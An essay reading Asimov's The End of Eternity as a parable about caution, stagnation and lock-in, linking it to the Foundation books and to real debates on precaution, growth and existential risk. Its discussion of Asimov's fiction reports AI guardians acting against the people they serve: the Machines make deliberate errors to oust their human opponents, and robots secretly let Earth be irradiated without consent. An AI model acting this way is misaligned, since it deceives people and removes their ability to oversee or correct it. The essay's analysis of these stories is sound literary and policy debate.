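# Asimov's The End of Eternity as a parable of safety, stagnation and lock-in

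## The novel: how Eternity works and how it ends

*The End of Eternity* (Doubleday, 1955) is a science fiction novel by Isaac Asimov, the American author of the Robot stories and the *Foundation* series. In the novel, an organisation called Eternity exists outside ordinary time and alters history to spare people suffering. Its members, the Eternals, do this across millions of years, and by their own standards they are good at it. None of them has realised that their work keeps human beings from ever getting far from Earth. Some later readers have taken the story as a parable about too much caution, others as one about unaccountable power. Both readings depend on the details of Eternity's procedure, which published summaries often get wrong, especially the centuries.

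### An organisation outside time

In the novel, Vikkor Mallansohn invents the Temporal Field, the basis of all time travel, in the 24th century, and later generations use it to found Eternity in the 27th. Eternity runs alongside history, with a Section for each century. The Eternals move between Sections in kettles, vehicles something like lifts, which go "upwhen" into the future and "downwhen" towards the past. An ordinary kettle cannot travel to before the 27th century. The Eternals call that earlier period the Primitive, and find it curious because it never changes. As a result, the book is, oddly, a time-travel story with almost no past in it, as the novelist Jo Walton (2010) points out in her essay *Time Control*.

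The Eternals also face a barrier upwhen. During the Hidden Centuries, from the 70,000th to the 150,000th, the doors from Eternity into ordinary time will not open. After the 150,000th they open again, but there are no people on Earth, and the Eternals do not know what happened in between.

Despite their name, Eternals age and die at the usual rate, so Eternity needs a steady supply of recruits. It takes boys of about fifteen from ordinary time, choosing only those whose disappearance will not change history. Women hardly ever meet that condition, which is why the Eternals are all men. Walton finds this implausible but grants that the plot needs it. A recruit never goes home. According to SciFi Mind, a review blog, he trains as a Cub, becomes an Observer and then, if he is good enough, a Specialist such as a Sociologist, a Technician or a Computer. (A Computer is a man who computes; the machines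 are called Computaplexes.) Cubs who do not qualify go into Maintenance and keep the place running. The Allwhen Council, a small group of senior Computers, heads Eternity and must approve every major intervention.

People living in ordinary time know that Eternity exists, but they think it is only a trading organization. Eternity does handle trade between centuries, and in the opening chapter, reproduced in *Excerpt* (2011) from the public broadcaster VPM, the 95th century sells liquor to nearly every other period and buys clover seed. The Eternals use this trade as a front and keep their rewriting of history secret.

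### How the Eternals change history

In the novel, only one history exists at a time. After a Reality Change replaces it with another, the old versions of people and events no longer exist, even in a parallel world.

Work on a Change starts with an Observer, who enters a century and gathers facts about it. He follows a chart of where he may be and when, so that his presence does no damage. Sociologists use his reports to describe the society and find what is going wrong with it. Computers then calculate how that century and the ones after it would run under different alterations, and other Specialists, the Life-Plotters, trace what would happen to particular individuals. From this work Eternity derives a target, the Maximum Desired Response, and a means of reaching it, the Minimum Necessary Change, which is the smallest intervention that Eternity calculates will produce the history it wants.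 Eternity keeps the intervention small because any further disturbance would have unintended effects.

The Technician carries out the change by stepping into ordinary time, often for a few minutes, and doing something trivial. SciFi Mind's examples are moving an object along a shelf and delaying someone for a few moments.

An early job of Andrew Harlan, the Technician at the centre of the story, shows how a small change can prevent a war. Harlan slips into the 223rd century and tampers with a mechanism, which makes a young man miss a lecture on mechanics. The man never takes up solar engineering, so a simple device arrives ten years late, and the delay removes a war in the 224th century from history. Nobody in the 224th knows that there was a war to avoid. Harlan justifies the work to himself by weighing its losses against its gains. The Change shortens some lives but lengthens more. It turns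 some people into different people, but the new ones are as human as the old and deserve life as much. A great work of literature never gets written, but Eternity's libraries hold copies.

That trade-off is easier to accept for a single war than for the practice as a whole. An instructor in VPM's excerpt tells trainees that one Change may affect as many as fifty billion people, and that a million or more of them may come out so different that they count as new individuals. The originals will never have lived, and only the Eternals have any record of them. Other people have no counterpart in the new history.

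The Eternals are uneasy about this, and they take it out on the Technicians. When Harlan arrives in a new Section, the corridors empty, and a Sociologist flinches away when Harlan brushes his sleeve, even though the Sociologist helped plan the Change that Harlan has come to make. In *The End of Eternity by Isaac Asimov*, a synopsis for a reference database, Lehman (2019) notes that the Eternals decide on Changes collectively and then blame the Technicians for the side effects.

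A reader commenting under Walton's essay raised a fair objection: if an early Change alters everything after it, the Eternals ought to start with the earliest centuries and work forwards, or they will keep spoiling their own work in later ones. Asimov avoids this problem by giving history inertia. The effects of a Change spread for some centuries and then die down, so a Section many centuries later can carry on undisturbed. The same inertia also works against the Eternals. As Webb remarks in *Isaac Asimov’s The End of Eternity*, a two-part dialogue about the book, history tends to smooth out their interference, so they have to keep intervening.

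The Eternals aim roughly for happiness, or at least the absence of misery. Walton considers it a lowest-common-denominator happiness. Webb sees no grand plan, only a case-by-case conservatism that targets wars, slavery and other gross inequality. The Eternals steer centuries away from nuclear research because it might lead to weapons. They regard space travel as a waste of resources and remove it wherever it appears. In the 2456th century, Harlan moves a container to a different place on the shelves, which eliminates that century's spaceships and their method of flight, which no other period has found. Art is also lost as a by-product of the Eternals' changes. Some of the technology survives inside Eternity because the Eternals take what they find useful before altering history so that ordinary people never have it.

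### Harlan, Noÿs and the closed circle

Harlan comes from the austere 95th century and thinks of himself as something like a monk. His one indulgence is Primitive history, for which he keeps a collection of twentieth-century magazines. Laban Twissell, a chain-smoking Senior Computer who leads the Allwhen Council, has taken him on as his personal Technician and for some reason encourages the hobby. Twissell even tells him to teach a recruit, Brinsley Sheridan Cooper, everything he knows about the Primitive.

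Then Hobbe Finge, an Assistant Computer who dislikes Harlan and resents Twissell, sends Harlan to spend a week observing the 482nd century, a rich, pleasure-loving period in which women hold the power. Harlan stays with Noÿs Lambent, a young aristocrat working as Finge's secretary, and falls in love with her. (Walton puts her in the 575th century, but that is Harlan's base.) Finge tells him afterwards that women of her class believe an Eternal can pass on eternal life to a lover, and that Eternity is about to remove this superstition with a Reality Change, which the Noÿs he knows will not survive.

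Harlan pressures a colleague into having a Life-Plotter look for Noÿs in the coming history. She does not exist there in any form, which Harlan welcomes because it means he can take her out of time without disturbing anything. Another reader commenting on Walton's essay noticed the same gap in Eternity's recruitment rule. Anyone from a history that the Eternals are about to cancel should be safe to remove, since the history their absence would affect will no longer exist. Harlan fetches Noÿs before the Change and hides her in an empty Section of Eternity in the 111,394th century, about eleven million years from now and deep inside the Hidden Centuries. This is a grave crime under Eternity's law.

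When he tries to go back to her, his kettle stops at the 100,000th century. He corners Finge with a weapon and accuses him of blocking the way out of jealousy. Finge denies it, but says that he has reported Harlan to the Council. The Council does nothing, so Harlan concludes that it must need him, and he works out why. Mallansohn built his Field in the 24th century with mathematics that nobody discovered until the 27th, so somebody must have carried it back to him. Cooper, who has been taking lessons in Primitive life, is obviously the courier.

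Twissell admits this and adds the part that even Cooper does not know. Mallansohn left a memoir, which the Council keeps secret. According to the memoir, the young man who arrives from the future ends by taking the inventor's name and place. The Mallansohn whom every Eternal reveres is therefore Cooper. Eternity must train Cooper and send him to the 24th century so that he can invent the Field, which makes possible the Eternity that will train him. Twissell's task is to see that everything happens as the memoir records, including Cooper's ignorance of who he is about to become. If the circle stays open, Eternity never begins. Webb calls the arrangement "circular existence" and suspects Asimov of wanting to make time travel collapse under its own weight. (Webb also has the recruit going to the 27th century, which is the date of Eternity's founding, while Walton puts the invention in the 23rd.)

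Harlan threatens to tell Cooper the truth unless Twissell returns Noÿs. Before he can, Twissell locks him in the control room, where the only working control is the lever that will send Cooper into the past. The memoir places Harlan at that lever, so his anger should make no difference. But Harlan breaks open the panel and alters the power, and Cooper overshoots the 24th century and lands somewhere in the early 20th.

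Eternity does not vanish, and once Twissell stops panicking, he concludes that they can still repair the damage. Cooper is stranded, but he knows about Harlan's magazines, so the sensible thing for him to do is place a message in one. Harlan searches them and finds a changed page in an issue from 1932. It has an advertisement with the words "All the Talk Of the Market", set over four lines whose first letters spell ATOM, with a drawing of a mushroom cloud behind them. A reader in 1932 would take it for a stock-market tip sheet, but an Eternal would recognize an atomic explosion, drawn years before anyone could have drawn one. Walton's commenters have argued over this too. One pointed out that any large enough blast can raise such a cloud and that a picture of the siege of Gibraltar showed one in 1782. Another replied that the clue is the cloud and the word together.

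Harlan refuses to say what he has found until he has Noÿs back, so he and Twissell go upwhen to fetch her. On the way, Twissell theorizes that human beings in the Hidden Centuries have evolved into something greater, want no interference, and have shut Eternity out. The block at the 100,000th century has gone. They find Noÿs, and Harlan agrees to go back to 1932 and recover Cooper if she comes too.

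### What happens in 1932

When they arrive, Harlan turns a blaster on Noÿs. He has realised that she comes from the Hidden Centuries. The Life-Plotter could not find her in the new history of the 482nd century because she had never belonged to the old one.

Noÿs admits it and explains herself. Her people have a form of time travel that shows them many possible futures. In every future with Eternity, they saw humanity put safety first, reach the stars only after other species had taken them, lose heart and die out. She has come to prevent Eternity from ever existing, and from the various ways to do this, she chose one in which she and Harlan stay together.

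Her intervention has two parts. First, nobody rescues Cooper, so he lives out his life in the 20th century, the 24th century gets no Temporal Field from him, and the circle never closes. Second, she intends to send a letter to a physicist in Italy that will set him on the track of splitting the atom by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Asimov doesn't name the physicist, but readers in 1955 would have thought of Enrico Fermi, who began such experiments in Rome in 1934. The letter will move the first nuclear explosion from the 30th century, when it happens in the history Harlan knows, to 1945. The altered history is thus the reader's own, while the history that led to Eternity had no bomb in the 20th century.

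Harlan objects that this is appallingly dangerous, and Noÿs does not deny it. Her people have found some chance that the Earth will end up radioactive, but she weighs that against the hope of a human Galactic Empire. In 2010, Walton found it hard to share the optimism of 1955 about giving people nuclear technology early.

Noÿs leaves Harlan to decide whether to shoot her, collect Cooper and save Eternity, or let her live. Lehman reads the outcome as a choice of love over the established order, which is partly right, but Asimov gives Harlan other reasons too. He thinks of the spite and stunted relationships of the Eternals he has known, and of men whose home centuries a Change has wiped out. Webb notes that Noÿs calls the Eternals pathological and that Harlan recognises the description. He does not fire, and that choice alone brings about the Change, before Noÿs has posted the letter. The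 kettle that brought them disappears, so Harlan knows that Eternity has now never existed, and the two are left to live in the twentieth century.

### How Asimov wrote it

Asimov got the idea for the book in December 1953, when he was leafing through an issue of *Time* dated 28 March 1932 and mistook a drawing of Old Faithful, the Yellowstone geyser, for a mushroom cloud. He wondered what it would mean if the picture had shown an atomic explosion, thirteen years before the first one, and his answer became a story about a stranded time traveller. He started it on 7 December and finished on 6 February 1954, at about 25,000 words. Horace Gold, the editor of *Galaxy Science Fiction*, rejected it within days. Asimov then showed it to Walter Bradbury at Doubleday, who thought it could become a novel. He delivered the longer version in December 1954, and the book came out in August 1955.

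The rejected novella, which Doubleday printed in 1986 in *The Alternate Asimovs*, ends the opposite way, with Eternity surviving. One character sabotages the mission into the past, and another, a loyal historian, goes back and repairs the damage. Noÿs is an ordinary woman of her century with no secret purpose, and a Reality Change erases her. Asimov thought this ending weak. For the novel he merged the saboteur and the rescuer into Harlan and gave Noÿs a mission of her own. The original idea was a puzzle about a magazine, so the case against Eternity came in only with the revision, when the plot needed somebody with a reason to want Eternity gone.

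### Existential risk, stagnation and value lock-in

Readers who now use the novel as a parable tend to describe it in terms that Asimov did not have. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so a species can suffer an existential catastrophe and survive. Stagnation is a lasting halt in technological and social development, without extinction. One example is millions of years of comfortable life on one planet, with spaceflight removed each time somebody invents it. If the halt were permanent, it would count as an existential catastrophe. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values, or one power, is so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. It does not require stagnation, since a society could go on inventing things, and even settle other planets, under rules that nobody could revise. The people who live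 under Eternity face both stagnation and lock-in. They do not get to the stars, and they cannot vote the Eternals out or even object to them, because they do not know that anyone is choosing their history.

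## How the novel connects to the Robot and Foundation books

Asimov's best-known fiction began as separate series. The Robot stories start in the near future, with intelligent machines programmed to protect people. The Empire novels take place thousands of years later, as the planet Trantor comes to rule the settled galaxy. The *Foundation* books follow the fall of that Galactic Empire and the attempt to build a second. Asimov joined the series into a single future history only in the 1980s. *The End of Eternity* came out in 1955, two years after the last volume of the original *Foundation* trilogy, and readers still disagree about whether it belongs in that history. If it does, humanity gained the Galactic Empire by losing Eternity, and Noÿs's gamble succeeded.

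### The links, and how firm they are

The most visible link is in the last chapter, where Noÿs hopes for a Galactic Empire. By 1955 Asimov had published six books about the rise and fall of such an Empire, so his regular readers would have recognised it. They might also have recognised the risk she accepts, since Earth is radioactive in *Pebble in the Sky* (1950), which Asimov then attributed to a nuclear war. The novel ends in 1932, so nobody in it learns whether the Empire she hopes for comes about.

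The neuronic whip, a weapon that causes pain by acting on the nerves, is much weaker evidence. It appears in *The Currents of Space* (1952) and other Empire stories, and *The End of Eternity* mentions it as something the Eternals had to remove from history. It therefore belongs to the history that Harlan cancels, so at most it shows that people might invent the same weapon twice. Asimov also reused his gadgets freely. A musical instrument from *Foundation and Empire* also appears in *The Stars, Like Dust*, which is little help in working out the chronology.

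Asimov's own account is stronger evidence. In his postscript to the original novella, printed in *The Alternate Asimovs* (1986), he wrote that he had wanted to tie the novel somehow to his earlier books about the Galactic Empire. By 1986 he was connecting nearly everything he had written, so hindsight may have coloured his account, but his revisions support it. In the novella, the history that produces Eternity has an atomic bomb in 1945, as ours does, and people are still on Earth twenty million years later. For the novel, Asimov moved the 1945 bomb into the history that escapes Eternity, which meant the reader's own world could lead to the Empire.

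### The fable in *Foundation's Edge*

The Eternals come up again in *Foundation's Edge* (1982), the first *Foundation* novel since 1953. Golan Trevize, a politician exiled by the Foundation, and Janov Pelorat, a scholar looking for the forgotten planet Earth, arrive at Gaia, a world whose inhabitants share one mind. In chapter 17, as the fan-written wiki TV Tropes notes, an old man there called Dom tells them a story about the Eternals.

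In Dom's story, the Eternals could step outside time and examine endless possible realities, and they had to choose the one that would suit humanity best. They found a universe in which Earth was the only planet in the Galaxy with a complex ecology and a species able to develop high technology. Dom adds that, by some accounts, the Eternals were robots. They wanted humans to be as secure as possible, which meant alone in the Galaxy, and they shut themselves down once they had arranged this.

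Hardly any of this fits the novel. Its Eternals are men, not robots, and they have a single history to work on. Only Noÿs's people can see many futures. The Eternals also cannot change anything before the 27th century, which is billions of years too late to decide where in the Galaxy complex life evolves. The novel's galaxy does contain other intelligent species, and the absence of Eternity gives human beings only a head start in reaching the stars. It is also hard to see how anyone on Gaia could have heard of Eternity, since after Harlan's choice it never existed, and the only people left who remember it are Harlan, Noÿs and the stranded Cooper, all in the twentieth century.

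The fable conflicts with the novel most seriously over safety. Dom's guardians give people the Galaxy to keep them safe, whereas in the novel people lose the Galaxy because the Eternals want to keep them safe. Anyone who takes the fable as a true account of what the Eternals did has to credit them with giving people the Galaxy, which is the opposite of the novel's case against them.

Asimov knew that *The End of Eternity* and *Foundation's Edge* did not fully match. In the afterword to the later book, reposted on a blog as *Foundation's Edge AFTERWORD* (2019), he sends readers to *The End of Eternity* for an account of the Eternals but warns that it is "not entirely consistent with the references in this new book". He puts the Empire novels in what he calls the "Foundation universe" and mentions *The End of Eternity* separately, without saying that it belongs there. He also left it out when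 he listed the books of his future history in order for *Prelude to Foundation* (1988).

Asimov probably wanted the fable for a different purpose, to explain why his galaxy has no aliens. A contributor to Wikipedia's *Talk:The End of Eternity* traces the all-human galaxy to John W. Campbell, the magazine editor who bought most of Asimov's early stories. Campbell liked human beings, and Western Europeans in particular, to come out ahead of any aliens. Asimov thought this bordered on racism and avoided the quarrel by leaving aliens out. Decades later, his fiction gave no reason why a galaxy with millions of inhabited worlds had no native civilisations, and the Eternals could supply one.

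Fans have tried to make the pieces fit. According to TV Tropes, most of them seem to regard the end of the novel as the event that makes the Robot and *Foundation* history possible, while a minority keep it out of the series altogether. Another contributor to the Wikipedia discussion proposes that robots later used Eternity's technology to pick a galaxy without competitors. Asimov wrote no such episode, and in a history without Eternity the robots would have had to invent time travel for themselves. It is simpler to treat Dom's story as what he calls it, a fable, which has come down garbled. The link to the Empire then rests on Noÿs's hope and Asimov's postscript, and those are enough for Webb's suggestion that the novel works as a prologue to the *Foundation* series. (Webb adds that Asimov had only just finished that series when he started the novel, which is true of the books, but the last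 of the magazine stories had appeared in 1950.)

### Did Asimov agree with Noÿs?

Noÿs wins her argument with Harlan, but she is a character with a mission, so Asimov's other fiction is a better guide to what he thought.

The Robot and *Foundation* books mostly support Noÿs's view of expansion. In *Lectio praecursoria*, the lecture given before the defence of a 2016 doctoral dissertation on the two series, Jari Käkelä (2017) identified the stagnation of humankind as a key crisis in them and frontier expansion as the solution Asimov's characters reach for. Käkelä traces this solution to American history and to Manifest Destiny, the nineteenth-century belief that the United States was bound to spread across its continent. The Spacers of the Robot novels are a good example of the stagnation. Descended from the first colonists from Earth, they live for centuries in great comfort, become complacent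 and lose the Galaxy to newer settlers. Since Käkelä found the pattern in other books, its presence in *The End of Eternity* suggests that Asimov habitually saw the problem as Noÿs does.

Käkelä uses "guardianship" to mean the constant steering of humankind by an enlightened few, and finds it throughout the two series. The people in these stories often resent being managed, yet the usual conclusion is that the managers should stay hidden, and hardly ever that everyone should have a vote. One hidden elite often turns out to have another behind it. Eternity fits this description in nearly every respect, but its best Technician gets rid of it, and Asimov treats that as a liberation.

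Asimov had treated a similar arrangement much more favorably five years earlier, in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). In that story, vast computers called the Machines run the world economy of the 2050s. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, discovers that they have been making small errors on purpose, just large enough to remove some of their human opponents from their positions. Byerley is horrified. Susan Calvin, the robot expert who has worked this out with him, thinks it may be wonderful, because there need never be another war. She allows that people might be happier in a simpler, pastoral society, in which case the Machines would lead them there, preferably without telling them. This is very close to what the Eternals do, including the use of minimal interventions, and Asimov gives Calvin the stronger side of the argument.

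The Second Foundation has a more ambitious aim. Hari Seldon founds psychohistory, a mathematics that predicts the behaviour of very large populations. He foresees thirty thousand years of barbarism after the Empire falls and devises a plan to cut this to a thousand. The first Foundation carries out the plan in the open, and the Second Foundation, a secret society of people who can read and adjust minds, keeps it on course. Webb calls the Eternals an "anti-Foundation" because, although both groups intervene secretly and mean well, the Second Foundation promotes progress across a galaxy and the Eternals sabotage it on one planet. Webb also thinks it matters that the Second Foundation works from within history and has to live with the results. This is a real difference, but it is little help to the people whose minds the Second Foundation adjusts, and Webb doubts that Asimov ever answered the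 objection on their behalf.

Asimov gives the Second Foundation an excuse that the Eternals lack. Käkelä's *Managing and Manipulating History*, an article on Asimov and his contemporary Robert Heinlein, argues that a constant sense of emergency justifies the manipulation in their stories. Civilisation is always about to collapse, so there is never time for slower, more democratic methods. Eternity is under no such pressure in its ordinary work. It has millions of years and can revisit a century as often as it likes, so its secrecy looks more like a habit than a necessity. Käkelä also notes that psychohistory yields only probabilities, and that the elite who read them remain free to choose while everyone else's future is settled for them. The same is true of the Computers' forecasts in Eternity.

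Of the guardians, two robots come closest to Noÿs's reasoning. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), R. Daneel Olivaw and the telepathic R. Giskard Reventlov discover a Spacer plot to make Earth's crust radioactive, and they let it go ahead. The radiation will build up slowly enough for people to leave, and the robots reason that people who have to leave will settle the Galaxy. Noÿs accepts a radioactive Earth as a risk of reaching the stars, whereas the robots rely on it to get people there. They do not ask the inhabitants, and Giskard's uncertainty about whether he has done right destroys him. This new explanation for Earth's radioactivity also weakens a link to the 1955 novel. Asimov had come to think that no war could make the crust radioactive without killing everybody, so in the joined history Earth's ruin does not result from the early nuclear age that Noÿs sets off.

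*Foundation's Edge* has the most explicit argument about guardians in the series. Harla Branno, the mayor who leads the first Foundation, tells an agent of the Second Foundation that her people will try to build an empire without Seldon's plan, because "Failure without it would, after all, be better than success with it." He replies that she has no idea what failure would be like for the people of the Galaxy. Noÿs could have taken Branno's side, but Branno has a personal stake in the argument, since she means to seize the Galaxy herself.

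Trevize has to choose between the two Foundations and Galaxia, an extension of Gaia's shared mind to the whole Galaxy. He picks Galaxia, partly because it would take centuries to build and people could still change course, while a victory for either Foundation would be immediate and irreversible. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986) he adds that invaders might come from another galaxy and only a united humanity could resist them. Noÿs also describes futures in which rival species defeat humanity, but her remedy is for humans to get out into space first. By Trevize's time they have already filled their own galaxy, and his remedy is for them to unite. He also learns that Daneel has been guiding events towards Galaxia. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation*, an essay on the series, complains that every serious option in these late novels involves somebody who knows better running things for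 everyone else. It calls Trevize's position "weaselly", because he thinks Galaxia is best for humanity but does not want to join it.

### Asimov as a centraliser

Reger (2025), in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, instead puts unity at the centre of Asimov's work. Reger follows the future history, with its setbacks, from nations to regional governments, a world government, a galactic empire and finally Galaxia, and concludes that Asimov saw ever greater political centralisation as good and perhaps inevitable. Asimov's essays support this reading and show that he took safety seriously. In the 1970s he complained that members of the United Nations were competing to hasten humanity's destruction. In a 1987 editorial he argued that somebody was going to govern him, either a distant bureaucrat or the neighbourhood bully, and that he would vote for the bureaucrat.

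Reger does not discuss *The End of Eternity*, which is an awkward case for the thesis. The Allwhen Council is an extremely distant bureaucracy that prevents wars over tens of thousands of centuries, yet Asimov has Harlan abolish it. Reger could reply that Eternity is not a government in the relevant sense, since it never unites the centuries it manages and their inhabitants do not know it rules them. Noÿs also wants to replace it with a Galactic Empire rather than local self-rule. The thesis survives if it is narrowed to say that Asimov liked large political unions provided they let people spread.

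*The End of Eternity* does not fit Reger's chronology, in which the early stories, from 1939 to 1957, do little to explore how centralised power corrupts, and Asimov turns to the subject only after his return to science fiction in 1982. The novel belongs to the early period, yet it is full of spiteful, secretive officials whose power has warped them. Asimov's doubts about guardians therefore did not simply grow with age. He approved of the Machines in 1950, condemned the Eternals in 1955, and thirty years later put robots in charge of pushing humanity off the Earth. He always wanted people to go to the stars, but he never settled whether they would get there with secret help or only once the helpers were gone. In an interview published in 1987 he said that science fiction teaches that "mankind by its actions can pick and choose" among possible changes, and should choose for the better. The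 Eternals would have agreed about choosing for the better, but they made the choice themselves instead of leaving it to mankind.

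## The case that choosing safety leads to stagnation

In 1932, Noÿs combines several claims as she tries to persuade a man with a blaster not to shoot her. She argues that people with the power to choose their own future will always choose the safe option. She also says that disasters and triumphs have the same causes: "In ironing out the disasters of Reality, Eternity rules out the triumphs as well." She believes that people find better solutions by struggling with a difficulty than by avoiding it, and she thinks delay in reaching the stars is fatal because other species are heading there too.

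If people always choose safety, and safety prevents triumphs as well as disasters, stagnation follows. Without struggle, a protected species would decline rather than stay as it is, and it couldn't catch up later because rivals would already be ahead.

The argument is strongest when nobody makes an obvious mistake. Harlan, for example, removes spaceships from the 2456th century. The Computers can forecast the misery that a Change will prevent over the next few centuries much more easily than the value of a lasting space programme a million years later, so the ships look like a waste of resources. When another century invents them, Eternity removes them again for the same sensible reasons. Repeated decisions like these can keep humanity on Earth for good without anyone in Eternity ever having to decide that it should stay there.

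Walton, in *Time Control*, reads the book mainly as a warning about benevolence. However kind the Eternals are, she argues, their power to change things leads them to make cautious changes, and spaceflight dies out each time. She also calls it a Cold War book, though it has no Soviets in it, and thinks the rhetoric of the Free World against Communism shaped Asimov's contrast between Eternity's planned centuries and a free, chaotic expansion among the stars. She is probably right about the rhetoric, but the early space race didn't fit the contrast. Two years after the novel came out, the Soviet Union, the leading planned economy, launched the first satellite, and in 1961 it put the first person into orbit. But the Soviet planners were trying to beat a rival, whereas the Eternals don't know they have one.

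### The same argument about real technology

The closest match to Noÿs's argument outside fiction is RWallace's *Why safety is not safe* (2009), a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The post does not mention the novel. It opens with a short story set in 3009, in which a librarian travels by horse and cart to find out why an earlier civilisation that had hoped to reach the stars disappeared. There is no trace of war or any other great catastrophe. He dies without an answer, and long afterwards, as the Sun brightens and the Earth changes, humanity dies out.

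RWallace's main historical example is China. In the 15th century its ocean-going ships were arguably better than Europe's, and Admiral Zheng He's fleets reached East Africa, but by the 16th century the fleets were gone. RWallace considers this a greater loss than the wars, plagues and famines China had survived, and thinks people overlook such losses because we evolved to notice threats like leopards and enemy tribesmen. In the past, when one civilisation faltered, another could carry on, but globalisation may leave no other to do so.

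This is good evidence that a society can lose an enormous future without noticing, but much weaker evidence that caution causes the loss. RWallace accepts that the immediate cause was political and that historians disagree about the underlying causes, and suggests that Europe did better because it was divided. That sounds more like a warning about a single authority than about safety.

*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a post on the Progress Forum, has a better example of caution backfiring. It applies Lewis Anslow's complaint that people wrongly treat technological stagnation as safer than acceleration to the campaign against nuclear power. Demand for electricity kept growing, so holding up nuclear plants meant burning more coal, which damaged the environment, even though the campaigners weren't asking for coal. The post, which doesn't mention Asimov either, doesn't go nearly as far as Noÿs does. It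 says there are risks in both directions, and that people who accept this can still disagree about whether to speed up, favour some technologies over others, or shut everything down.

The precautionary principle in law holds that regulators should avoid a risk until somebody has shown it to be safe. Hardly anyone disputes its weak forms. The Wingspread Declaration, drawn up by a meeting of environmentalists in 1998, states a strong form. It calls for precautions even where nobody has established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A regulator who applied it consistently could not regulate, refrain from regulating, or do anything in between.

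Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to guide people only because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, they assume that nature is benign, and they react to dangers that come easily to mind, often without asking how likely they are. They also neglect the wider effects of regulation. His argument is based on behavioural economics, but it explains well how well-meaning people could keep making the Eternals' choice. It also qualifies Noÿs's argument, because if Sunstein is right, the Eternals err by counting too few risks. An Eternity that had counted alien competition among its dangers might have promoted spaceflight for the sake of safety.

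Direct uses of the novel are rarer and carry less weight. Seldon Crisis' *Eternity and Imperfection*, an episode of a podcast about Asimov's fiction, quotes Noÿs's speech to argue for settling Mars. The host is answering a listener who wants humanity to live in rotating space habitats with Earth's gravity and ideal air. The host likens this to Eternity, arguing that people who have everything they need will stop evolving, as sharks did, while Mars would force its settlers to adapt to radiation, cold, dust and weak gravity. The host would still build the habitats too. Orange Pill Wiki's *The End of Eternity*, an entry in a minor online reference work, applies the book to AI, calling Eternity an archetype of "the benevolent AI that goes wrong through successful optimization". The reading fits the novel loosely, since the Eternals are people and their computers only carry out instructions.

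Noÿs's argument would count against a current proposal for a global ban on advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this proposal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because they think superintelligent AI would almost certainly end humanity. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) notes that their ban would also cover the computing infrastructure for such AI and research into better algorithms. The ban would have no end date, although they seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Someone reasoning like Noÿs would reply that governments can picture the disasters a ban prevents, but not the cures and discoveries it also prevents. Under the ban, humanity might live on Earth in moderate comfort for a hundred thousand years, until an asteroid ended it. Supporters could answer that the ban covers one technology and still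 allows spaceflight, which the Eternals removed.

### Where the premises are weak

Noÿs's people are the best counterexample to her claim that those who can choose their future will choose safety. They can see many possible futures, so they have more power to choose than the Eternals had, and they pick the one with the atomic bomb. Her claim therefore can't be true of everyone who can choose, though it might hold for an organisation that judges one Change at a time and blames its Technicians when something goes wrong.

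The claim that good and bad outcomes have the same causes has better support. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, published the same year as the novel. Von Neumann thought useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". But he drew a very different lesson from Noÿs's. He saw only relative safety, achieved through a long series of small, correct decisions made day by day or year by year, which is how an Eternal could also describe his own job.

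Even if dangerous inventions can't be separated from beneficial ones, people may be able to choose which arrive first. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, whose effect depends greatly on whether somebody builds it before or after many countries have long-range nuclear missiles. Noÿs also changes the order of inventions, since her letter causes the bomb to be invented about a thousand years earlier.

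Her claim about struggle applies only to difficulties that people survive. Seldon Crisis points to early humans, whom harsh new environments made more capable, but the host also says that many branches of the human family died out, and those branches faced harsh environments too. Sharks have survived. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods by which a small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. He expects somebody to discover one eventually if research continues under present institutions. For the worst of them, which humanity would not survive to learn from, the only defence may be to avoid the research that leads there.

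### Can faster growth be safer?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a careful economic argument that slowing down can backfire, and the argument doesn't depend on struggle or rivals. It starts by assuming that the hazard rate, the chance that civilisation destroys itself in any given period, depends only on the level of technology. If X is the hazard rate added up over all future time, the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−X).

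If technology stops at a level where the hazard is small but not zero, the hazard adds up without limit and a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. A world returned to 1924 might be safer for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. Civilisation has a chance only if later technology drives the hazard towards zero fast enough for the total to be finite. If it does, moving faster reduces the total risk, even if the danger rises in the short run, because less time is spent at each dangerous level. If it doesn't, a catastrophe is certain anyway, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that.

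This doesn't show whether technology will become safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption to buy safety. The planner may be able to reduce the hazard even if every new technology is more dangerous than the last. A poor society has urgent uses for its money and accepts the risks. As it gets richer, it gains less from further consumption and has a more valuable future to protect, so it spends more on safety. The hazard rises and then falls, and humanity gets through one dangerous period. Long-run survival is possible only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough as people get richer and growth isn't too slow.

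In this model, people become more cautious as they get richer, as Noÿs would expect. Their spending on safety holds back consumption, but technology grows fast enough that they keep getting richer. So Noÿs could be right that people with a choice will choose safety, but wrong that this leads to stagnation.

The gain from speed is modest. In an example with a current hazard of 0.1% a year, Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the chance of long-term survival at about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. A small side effect could cancel that, and they describe several ways in which it might:

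- The danger may come from developing new technologies and not from having them. If each invention is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, the speed of the pulls makes no difference, and stopping altogether is the safest course.
- Growth may be unbalanced. In one of their examples safeguards improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival drops from something positive to zero.
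- Governments may handle the risks badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefit.

They also say that none of this is an argument against regulating dangerous technologies. Growth helps in their model largely because it brings severe regulation sooner.

Eternity doesn't fit the model well. The Eternals can remove a war from history after it has happened, so the hazard may be close to zero in the centuries they manage. Humanity goes extinct in the Hidden Centuries, which the Eternals can't enter.

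### What a delay costs

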